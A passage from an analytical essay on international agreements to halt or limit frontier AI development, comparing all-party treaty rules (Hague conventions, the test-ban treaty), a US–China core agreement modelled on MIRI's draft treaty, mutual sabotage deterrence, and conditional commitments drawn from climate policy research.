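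The size of the relative loss is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American advances, such as by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, the advances Chinese companies could learn from would be roughly six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, perhaps without an agreement with China.

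That conclusion holds better for delayed releases than for limits on computing power, which ChinaTalk expects to reduce the American lead. American companies are also trying to stop the copying. If they succeed, China will fall further behind but will then advance at its own speed. An American pause would then shrink the lead month by month, so a lead of a year or so could not support an indefinite halt.

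### A clause that made everyone's duties depend on everyone

The idea that rules should bind a state only if they bind every state is much older than AI. Under Article 2 of the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, the rules applied only between states that were parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. The 1899 version released the parties as soon as a state outside the convention joined the war. Governments included these clauses so that their armies would not have to obey rules that an enemy's ally could ignore.

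The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, which had signed the 1907 convention but never ratified it. Montenegro and the Ottoman Empire hadn't ratified it either. Read literally, the clause meant that the convention did not apply even between Germany and France, which both had. Lawyers could fall back on the 1899 version, which Serbia had accepted, but it had a similar weakness.

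In practice the warring governments generally kept treating the rules as binding and accusing each other of breaking them. Britain and Germany negotiated further agreements on prisoners in 1917 and 1918. The best-known collapse of a Hague rule was caused by a state that had accepted it. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, and it too would lapse if a non-party entered the war. Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, arguing that cylinders weren't projectiles. The United States, which had refused to join the declaration, did not enter the war until two years later.

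The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war reversed the clause. Under Article 82, the convention binds the belligerents that are parties to it even if another belligerent is not. The First World War had shown that one small state's failure to ratify could, in law, strip millions of prisoners of protection. The old rule also had little military justification, because a state gains little by starving its prisoners, and a German prisoner of the French needs food whether or not Serbia has ratified a treaty.

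The change mattered in the Second World War because the Soviet Union was not a party to the convention. Under the old clause, its entry into the war would have ended Germany's duties under the convention to British prisoners, but under the new one those duties remained in force. About 4% of British and American prisoners in German hands died, compared with more than half of Soviet ones. Nazi racial policy explains much of the difference, and fear of reprisals against German prisoners explains some of the rest, so the figures don't measure what Article 82 achieved. But the partial agreement did survive, though imperfectly, in a war that included a very large state outside it.

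### When one breach frees every party

An agreement between two states can protect prisoners, but limiting weapons often requires more states to take part. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who drafted reports on treaty law for the United Nations in the 1950s, called disarmament obligations interdependent because each party performs them on the understanding that all the others will. He contrasted them with humanitarian duties, which a state owes regardless of what others do.

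Article 60(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a version of this distinction for serious breaches of treaties with more than two parties. The other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty towards the offender alone. Under Article 60(2)(c), any party may suspend the treaty for itself if a serious breach "radically changes the position of every party".

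If Pakistan broke a warhead cap it shared with China and India, India would gain little from a right to suspend the cap towards Pakistan alone, because any extra warheads India built could also strike China. Article 60(2)(c) would free India from the cap altogether, but it would free China too.

This is an all-or-nothing rule about whether a treaty continues, but it is weaker than the Hague clause because a breach doesn't end the treaty automatically and each party can decide to carry on. Article 60 also doesn't apply to states that never joined. Their conduct matters through other provisions, such as the one in many arms control treaties that lets a party leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Governments can also write their own rules on breach into a treaty, which take precedence over Article 60. They could, for instance, allow only a proportionate response,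 or require a vote before any party suspends a limit.

A cap on training compute would probably count as interdependent, because a state that secretly exceeded it might gain a decisive lead over all the others. It is harder to argue that a breach by a country with few chips changes every state's position, so it would help if the drafters of an AI treaty settled in advance which states' breaches would release which others from their obligations. Amir's rule on lethal force is more like the protection of prisoners. If a state benefits from keeping its own weapons under human control, a rival's breach is a poor reason to stop.

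### Forty-four ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but under Article XIV it cannot take effect until 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* describes these as the members of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was an attempt to name every capable state, but it is fixed, so it leaves out the United Arab Emirates, which has since opened a nuclear power station.

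The conference worked by consensus, and its negotiations ended without one in August 1996, largely because India, which wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, objected. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). India could not block the text there, but it was one of the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty, so it could still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

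A need for unanimity also gives states bargaining power. China wanted to keep the right to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as mining, and the other delegations feared that it would reject the treaty without some concession. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Canada drafted a clause that let future conferences consider such explosions, but only if every party agreed, and China accepted it. This concession gave China almost nothing, but a state with a veto can ask for more.

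Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Worldwide, 179 states have ratified, but the most recent ratification among the 44 was Indonesia's in 2012, according to the dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025).

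Russia justified withdrawing its ratification by pointing to the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. President Vladimir Putin spoke of a "tit-for-tat response", Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, wrote that the withdrawal put the two countries "on an equal footing", according to TASS's *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (2023). PRIO's *Putin Uses Valdai Club to Repeat Nuclear Bluff* pointed out that Putin left out China, which hadn't ratified either. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave no reason in his formal letter, which the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023) reproduces. He confirmed that Russia would remain a signatory and keep working with the body preparing to run the treaty.

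Russian officials also promised not to test nuclear weapons unless the United States did so first. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), Ulyanov described a wider condition in November 2026, saying that Russia would have to respond in proportion if the United States or any other state tested. On that wording, Russian restraint could depend on whether North Korea tests.

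The episode is weak evidence against McBride and Thierer's claim that agreements never bind illiberal states. Russia kept its ratification for 23 years while the United States, whose Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999, did not ratify it. But the treaty had not taken effect, so Russia gave up little by ratifying it.

The treaty's supporters can still claim that partial restraint has worked. There have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 in the five decades from 1945, and every state known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature is one that never signed it. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that 188 states had committed themselves by signing (Черненко, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*). The organisation's monitoring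 network is more than 90% complete and can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so inspections can't settle the United States' accusation that China has tested in secret, which China denies.

Requiring every state to join also makes failure likely even when each state is likely to join. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, there would be only about a 10% chance that all of them ratified, but about a 93% chance that at least 40 did.

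Requiring only a set number of ratifications would not have solved this treaty's problem, however. Only 35 of the 44 states have ratified, and seven of the missing nine have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its own. A treaty that took effect with 35 members would have bound Britain and France but none of the other nuclear powers. Supporters of the strict view are right that such an agreement would be far from complete.

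The case for binding nobody until everyone joins is weaker. Such a rule protects states that fear going first, since a state that ratifies accepts no inspections until all the others have joined. But fear of going first can't be the only obstacle to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Eight of the states that must ratify it have stayed out for 30 years, and Russia ratified it but later withdrew its ratification. The rule also blocks smaller bargains. If the United States and China both ratified tomorrow, seven other states could still keep the treaty from taking effect. Had the negotiators let it apply between whichever states had ratified, the two could then open their test sites to each other's inspectors without waiting for the other seven.

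## The view that the United States and China can bind or hold back the rest

A treaty that needs 44 particular states to ratify it can go 30 years without taking effect. Supporters of a *core agreement*, one among only the leading states, would let the United States and China start alone and deal with everyone else afterwards. The fullest plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

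Proponents agree with the strict view that a halt must reach every country, because an ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. But they think only the United States and China must sign the agreement, because they expect these two to draw in nearly all other states and to suppress dangerous AI development in the rest.

They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". For these figures they cite a comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. A comparison of how far one country's models trail another's can't show how fast the laggards will improve once the leaders stop. If the laggards have been learning from the leaders, they may slow down.

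The six months is close to the seven that ChinaTalk reported and that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also uses. The couple of years is less certain, because Scher and colleagues don't say which country or company would come next. They also note that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so the two years are the time an outsider would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, which might still be well short of superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and for most of that time it would depend on what the two leaders did about outsiders.

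### What the two leaders would agree to

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For models that already exist, the ban on further training would start at 10²³. These numbers come from the November 2025 report, and MIRI's shorter, later *Summary* repeats them. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation. Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat the numbers "only as guesses".

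Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations, or two years for 10²⁴. Parties would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Without such restrictions the cap would lose its effect, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year.

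An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body beneath it. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's proposals. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, in writing, every run above 10²² FLOP in any member state. Other parties could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to it. The Council would also have to agree before inspectors visited a suspected site at short notice, so either country could block such a visit on its own territory. This helps explain why the draft provides for separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts.

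Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to this point. The two governments would start with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, go on to exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, and only then negotiate limits. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 are early steps on that route.

### Limits in place of consent

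Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed outside. The technical body would have to authorise and track any sale to that state of other chips made with processes of 28 nanometres or finer, which many everyday products contain. A state that joined could keep its AI chips and buy more, under supervision. In a post about non-parties, MIRI proposes other inducements, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.

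If these measures failed, parties could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII allows "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that takes such action must explain publicly what it is targeting and stop once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

A core agreement limits what an outsider can do instead of relying on its consent. In the four-state example, D's refusal to hold back led the others to refuse too, because C would have lost 3 to D for a gain of only 2. If A and B cut off D's chips and this reduces C's loss to 2, C will hold back whatever D decides, so B and A can too. Benefits for joiners also help, because if membership adds 1 to C's gain, C can bear the full loss of 3. If holding back would leave D worse off by 1, a sanction that imposes a penalty of 1 for building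 is enough to change D's decision, as long as C holds back.

This works well if C fears relative loss, because C only needs D to have too little AI to matter. It is much harder if C fears a shared danger, because D would have to stay below the dangerous level for as long as the agreement lasted. Suppose ten outsiders each have a 0.5% chance per year of getting past the controls. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the 20-year chance is still about 18%. These figures assume that the outsiders' chances are independent and never change, whereas a coalition might tighten its controls after a near miss. But they show why a plan that could contain outsiders for two years might fail over twenty.

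### A year's notice or four months

Under Article XV of the November 2025 draft, a party may withdraw by invoking its supreme interests, as in many arms control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it worked towards superintelligence. Article XV on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same terms, except that a body called ISIA supervises the withdrawal instead of the Council and its technical body.

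Finke recommends letting states leave a cap on training compute with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most comparable treaties. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China sign the cap, while some weaker outsiders keep a small but real capacity to develop frontier AI. The signatories can't switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly out of concern for their reputations. Then an outsider that used to be far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period is meant to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead.

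Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. How firmly the signatories are bound to each other would thus depend on outsiders' prospects. Even without the clause, a signatory might be able to withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden rise could qualify.

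The four months would start only when a signatory detected the construction and gave notice. If the outsider had already been building in secret for two months, its data centre would be ready two months before the notice expired, though it would still have to train a model. Finke also warns that construction may get faster. However, the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, which would justify a notice period as long as MIRI's.

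Short notice also makes mistakes more harmful. If the United States gave notice because of a third country's data centre, China would have four months to find out whether the fear was justified before it faced an unrestrained rival. Under the MIRI draft, a party that feared an outsider would have to wait a year to withdraw and could lose its chips, so it would be more sensible to stop the outsider than to race it. Which rule is better depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI is, since outrunning a rival is pointless if the winner would lose control of what it built.

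### How the means could spread

A plan that relies on limiting outsiders' means to build advanced AI gets weaker as those means spread. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they all later wanted to. Peter Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, and the paper starts from that draft's system of compute limits and monitored chips.

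Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly through both smuggling and legal sales, and even a small share of the world's total could be enough for a large secret training run. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips, so publicising a plan like MIRI's could encourage outsiders to buy early.

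Better methods make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. After ten years at the slowest rate, a single H100 could train it in about two days. Outsiders with few chips would probably not improve their methods that fast, and MIRI thinks they would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. But research published anywhere would help them.

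Training a dangerous model could do more lasting damage. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. If a developer in one of the core states trained a dangerous model before the agreement began, its rivals might never be sure it had been deleted. Barnett judges this kind of loss, like progress in methods, almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips would be hard to reverse, while a government that refuses inspections today could still change its mind.

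Barnett's plan also assumes that the United States and China can each bring in their allies. This would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI or if fewer lined up behind either power. The two powers would, in practice, also need the consent of any such country that depends on neither of them for its security or its chips. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement harder still, because it could cut off diplomacy and give both sides a reason to speed up.

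Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking chips now, keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections, and sell small buyers remote access instead of the chips themselves. These steps are much less burdensome than a halt, but they would mean treating outsiders unequally years before anyone had offered them a treaty.

### Threats of sabotage among several states

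Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 the researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and the threat alone might deter it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a similar situation "Threat of Sabotage". It is attractive because it requires little cooperation, but it is stable only if states can monitor and damage each other's projects. Developers would need security that keeps their models from terrorists but still lets foreign governments in. Large training runs are fairly easy to find and attack because they need thousands of chips, but this could change. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as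 high.

With more than two states, each project faces more rivals that could stop it. If each rival has a 50% chance of finding and disabling a project, three rivals acting independently have an almost 88% chance of stopping it. But adding states also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per year of misreading any given rival's project as a bid for dominance and attacking it. With two states, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is about 10%. With four states, each of which could attack three rivals, the chance is about 46%.

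With several rivals, a state would also find it harder to know whom to blame for an attack. A country with three rivals rather than one might retaliate against the wrong state when its data centre fails mysteriously. Each rival may prefer to let another take the risk of attacking, so a project that all of them oppose could go ahead. A state with no frontier project of its own can attack others without having a similar target for them to hit in return, so its victims would have to threaten something else.

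In a chain, a state can use sabotage to interfere with a rivalry that is not its own. A could disable D's project to keep C from building, because a project in C would worry B, and one in B would worry A. D would see an attack by a country it had never threatened. The MIRI draft authorises much the same act, but it sets a limit that D could stay under, whereas under mutual sabotage every state decides for itself how much progress is too much.

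### Who has agreed to this?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The parties to the MIRI draft can promise not to punish one another for attacking an outsider's data centre, but that promise doesn't make the attack lawful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to imminent attacks, but it is much harder to extend it to a training run that might contribute to superintelligence years later.

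The UN Security Council could impose binding measures on every UN member, which would answer much of the legal objection. But Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes there, so the core agreement would need at least three more governments not to use them.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already act against dangerous programmes, whether or not the law allows it, and that written rules make abuse less likely. Their Executive Council would review each protective action to decide whether it was necessary and proportionate. But because the Council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American strike without American agreement, or a Chinese strike without Chinese agreement, and those are the two countries most able to carry one out.

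Middle powers would have other reasons for resentment. Their developers would have to show training code and data to inspectors from the two leading AI powers, who could refuse permission. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A French or Indian company might reasonably suspect that its competitors' governments were studying its work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a model for much of the draft, also privileges some members, but it at least commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

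The draft addresses some of these complaints. The United States and China would pay the regular budget between them and would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of a facility. MIRI argues that smaller countries in particular gain from joining after the founders have done the expensive early monitoring. The Council can also add new members, and Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to bargain for seats.

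New seats would make the agreement more legitimate but harder to run, because every new member would have a veto. Admitting the states most likely to resent exclusion would therefore recreate inside the Council the unanimity problem that a core agreement was supposed to avoid.

### Outsiders with nuclear weapons

The draft's examples of forcible prevention are Iraq in the 1990s and Iran, which suffered cyber sabotage around 2010 and air strikes in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A military strike on a data centre in Russia, India or Pakistan would risk nuclear war, so threatening one would be a weak deterrent because no sane government would carry it out.

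Pressure short of force can also fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They reply that a state leaving their agreement would lose its right to AI infrastructure and would still face protective actions if it took up dangerous AI work. They also argue that leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI programmes would be willing to act against others. But that fear would not make a nuclear-armed target less dangerous, and the target's government might not share it.

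The draft essentially abandons coercion for permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states, accepting that they "will only join this agreement if it is in line with" their security and economic interests. So the two leaders can impose limits without consent only on states that they can safely coerce or that depend on them for chips. A nuclear-armed state with its own chip supply would still have to agree, so it would remain a full link in the chain.

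### Work moved abroad

A country outside a core agreement can undermine it, even with no AI programme of its own, by giving a member somewhere to cheat. An American or Chinese laboratory might move forbidden research to a friendly country beyond the inspectors' reach. Even if neither did, each government might suspect the other of allowing it. Skilled researchers might also emigrate, and MIRI worries that a few of them could greatly help a foreign programme. Companies that obey the limits could lose business to foreign ones that don't, and might then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement or leave it.

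The draft would forbid parties and people within their jurisdiction from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping prohibited research. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. MIRI also proposes paid positions in safer fields for former AI developers, so that outsiders would have to offer more to hire them.

Frontier researchers are so few that this is more plausible than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget for a frontier model. With so few, the departure of a dozen might be noticeable, but it would also matter more. Barnett stresses the danger that AI systems could do the research themselves. Interviews would then be less useful, because a government could move a copy of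 a model abroad without anyone travelling.

Limits on chips address part of this, because emigrants need hardware and any chips they rented in member countries would be supervised. However, an outsider with only 1,000 H100-class chips, which would cost around $31 million at the 2025 price, could reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. Reaching the limit would not by itself give the outsider superintelligence, since existing models have already passed it. But the coalition would have to track quite small numbers of chips across the world, and smugglers have probably already taken at least 100,000 H100s into China despite American controls.

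### Starting with the middle powers

The first coalition could instead leave out both leaders. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers use their combined influence to press the superpowers into restraint. Such a coalition would avoid the complaint that two countries were dictating to the rest. It would also give a say to states that have no hope of winning the race but could suffer from its outcome.

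Some middle powers have leverage. MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China couldn't deny chips to outsiders without these suppliers' help. Finke's founding group of NATO and China would include the Netherlands but leave out Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan is a difficult case because Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

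Most middle powers would lose little by giving up superintelligence, because they were not going to build it. They would contribute by withholding what the United States and China need. That would take years to work, since both countries already have large stocks of chips. It would also be risky, because South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands all depend on the United States for their defence, and any of them might settle privately with Washington instead of holding out with the others. An embargo would also make China's own chip industry more valuable, giving China a further reason to finish it.

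The suppliers could more plausibly play a smaller role by refusing to enforce a bargain between the two leaders unless they had a say in its terms. They could ask, for example, for seats on the Council or a rule that no country could veto an inspection of itself.

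## The view that conditional and partial promises can be joined up

A core agreement works only if its members can bring in or hold back everyone else. Supporters of a third approach would let each state set its own terms. A *conditional commitment* is a binding promise that takes effect only once other states are certain to take the actions it names, so a government can make one without having to act first. Researchers developed the idea mainly for climate policy, where every country gains from others' emissions cuts but would rather avoid the cost of its own.

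### How a chain of promises takes effect

Suppose country D promises to cut its emissions by 10 units whatever anyone else does. C promises to cut 10 if D does, B makes the same promise about C, and A about B. D's promise triggers C's, which triggers B's, which triggers A's. The total cut is 40 units, and A never had to negotiate with D.

If D instead makes its cut conditional on A's, the promises form a ring and no country has to move first. The promises are still consistent, because if all four countries cut, all four conditions hold. Whether they take effect depends on how the laws are worded. If each law takes effect only once another country has actually cut its emissions, none ever will. If it is enough that another law obliges that country to cut, all four can take effect at the same moment, provided the countries share a rule for working out which promises go together.

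Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a rule for combining conditional promises in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*. Each country would pass a law stating its offers and conditions, and bind itself to the largest set of emissions cuts that satisfies every country's law at once. They model this on a compact in which American states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the participating states control a majority of electors.

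In their example, A offers one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each offer 8 if the world total reaches 30. The four offers add up to 34, which satisfies B, C and D. A's formula would give 17, so A owes its maximum of 10. All four promises become binding when the last law passes, without a treaty. (The quantities only illustrate the rule, since the whole world emits about 11 gigatonnes of carbon a year.)

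The arrangement in this example fails if any one country drops out. If D never passes its law, for instance, the other three can reach only 26, so B and C have no obligations and A has nothing to match. A set of voluntary laws can therefore depend on every country taking part, even if nobody intended that. If B, C and D had asked for a total of 24 instead of 30, any three of the countries could have gone ahead without the fourth.

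In the four-state example, A would promise to hold back if B does, D if C does, and C only if both B and D do. B would require only A's restraint if its loss to C is 1, but both A's and C's if the loss is 4. If all four file their promises in a common register, the promises take effect together, so the states move from a race to universal restraint in one step and none has to go first. The register can't remove the links between states, however. If D files nothing, C's promise doesn't take effect, and A and B can still have a deal of their own only if B's loss to C is 1.

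### What the theory assumes

Heitzig and colleagues rely on a proof about countries that choose conditional promises instead of actions. If no group of countries would want to revise its promises together, the outcome is one that no group could improve on by itself. Countries that can talk beforehand should be able to settle on such an outcome straight away. Heitzig and colleagues also had computer programs learn by trial and error to make the promises. In a simple emissions game, the programs did significantly better with negotiation than without it, but they did not reach the predicted outcomes. Results from a larger model of the climate and the world economy were mixed, and the researchers do not offer them as evidence. Every simulation assumed that countries keep their promises.

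A single round of promises can end in a small cut even when everyone would prefer a larger one. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026), a paper marked "very preliminary", proposes a mechanism in which each player submits two statements every round. A player can use one to secure what the group already does and the other to offer more if the rest do too, so a bolder offer doesn't put the existing deal at risk. The mechanism picks a combination that fits at least one statement from every player, then resets everyone's statements to match it. Oechssler proves that if players make only offers that can't leave them worse off than in the previous round, the process ends at an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The players don't need to know how much the others care.

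The proof assumes that players can bind themselves, that nobody is ever harmed by another's contribution, that some outcome is better than the present one for every player who cares what the others do, and that players expect others to repeat their last statements. The arrangement is stable because, after each reset, every player's condition requires exactly what the others now contribute. If one player cuts back, no combination of contributions meets everyone's conditions, and all players return to the uncooperative starting point. The mechanism needs no treaty, but supporters of partial restraint may not like this all-or-nothing result. If the four states had reached universal restraint this way, D's exit would free A and B as well, although the two could propose a smaller deal in the next round.

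Unequal countries may want to make unequal promises. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, study two countries that first announce the rates at which they will match each other's emissions cuts, then decide how much to cut unprompted. For example, country 1 might promise to cut two units for each unit country 2 cuts unprompted, while country 2 promises half a unit for each of country 1's. If country 1 then cuts 10 units unprompted and country 2 cuts 4, matching brings their totals to 18 and 9. Molina and colleagues show that the two countries will choose rates that multiply to 1, as 2 and 0.5 do, which fixes the ratio between their totals. Both countries then emit less and are better off than with no agreement.

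If both countries can go back on their matching rates, however, the promises are "cheap talk" and the benefit disappears. Nobody has proved the result for more than two countries. Molina and colleagues think a larger scheme would probably need every country to sign, because outsiders would emit more as members emitted less. They suggest that the agreement could take effect only once all had signed, to reassure countries worried about such increases. So even a mechanism that lets countries set their own terms may bring back the rule that has held up the test-ban treaty.

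Results are less encouraging when promises must be self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements can do little to improve on no agreement when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough. The three-member limit in the model Harstad works through therefore applies to one kind of problem.

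Repeated dealings can replace binding promises in some cases. *Keeping climate in check* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) gives the example of three gardeners who share their carrots equally. If one of them, Berta, cultivates three square metres less than she promised, the next year she has to do more and the others less, while the total stays the same. Each gardener's new duty is her usual share plus a multiple of her shortfall minus the average shortfall. If the multiple is 2, Berta owes four extra square metres and the other two owe two fewer each. Once she has done the extra work, everyone goes back to her usual share.

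Keeping the total constant removes the temptation to forgive the cheat, because the group as a whole would gain nothing by doing so. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required a country to make up 1.3 times its shortfall in the next period. That would push the total above the best level, so all the members might prefer to waive the penalty. But the gardeners' rule still works only if everybody can see what everybody else contributed, the cheat cares about next year, and extra work can make up for a lost year.

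### Whether conditional offers move anyone

Oechssler cites laboratory experiments in which a version of the mechanism for conditional promises worked in groups of up to 15 people. Oechssler and a colleague also used a variant to raise over €60,000 for Ukraine. Donors promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much, so a pledge of €50 took effect only if at least 50 people pledged €50 or more. In both settings the organisers could check the promises, and nobody had reason to fear another participant's success.

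In a laboratory experiment reported in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) tested whether one player's conditional promise encourages others to contribute. In each group of four, a leader moved first and three followers then chose at the same time. The researchers varied whether the leader's promise was credible and how much keeping it would affect the followers' welfare. Both factors raised contributions significantly, but only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. Rivals would probably be similarly reluctant to match a leading AI power's conditional offer of restraint if the terms locked in its lead.

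Conditional offers did badly in the largest test of public opinion. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) reports three online survey experiments run in October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate summit. The experiments questioned more than 10,000 people, with at least 1,000 in each of ten countries, including the United States, China and India.

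In the first experiment, people said how much their own country should cut its emissions by 2030, after reading that the average country needed to cut 30%. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge and answered again. The researchers tailored the pledge to each person's first answer. Someone who had said 40% might read that the other country would cut 30%, 40% or 50% regardless of what others did. Or the country might promise 30% or 40% regardless, plus another 10% if others agreed to the same. Only the unconditional pledge above the person's own figure raised the cut they wanted at home, and it did so only slightly. A pledge of 30% plus a conditional 10% made people less ambitious than a firm 40%. It made no consistent difference whether people thought the foreign country was similar to their own. (A coding error forced the researchers to leave the German answers out of the pooled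 result.)

In the second experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should get priority for financial and technical help. Making the last 10% of a country's pledge conditional on aid reduced support for that country, unless it had also made large unconditional promises. In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They generally preferred unconditional pledges up to 30%, the level they had read was necessary. Above that level, making the last 10% conditional raised support by around five percentage points. So conditional offers seem more useful for reassuring voters at home than for winning over foreigners.

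These results count against the hope that announcing a condition will by itself lead others to make commitments too, but they don't test the register. Survey respondents read about pledges that no law enforced, and they couldn't trigger the other country's extra cut through their own decisions, as a government facing a binding offer could. Aklin and colleagues also allow that such pledges might influence officials or interest groups who follow negotiations more closely than the public does.

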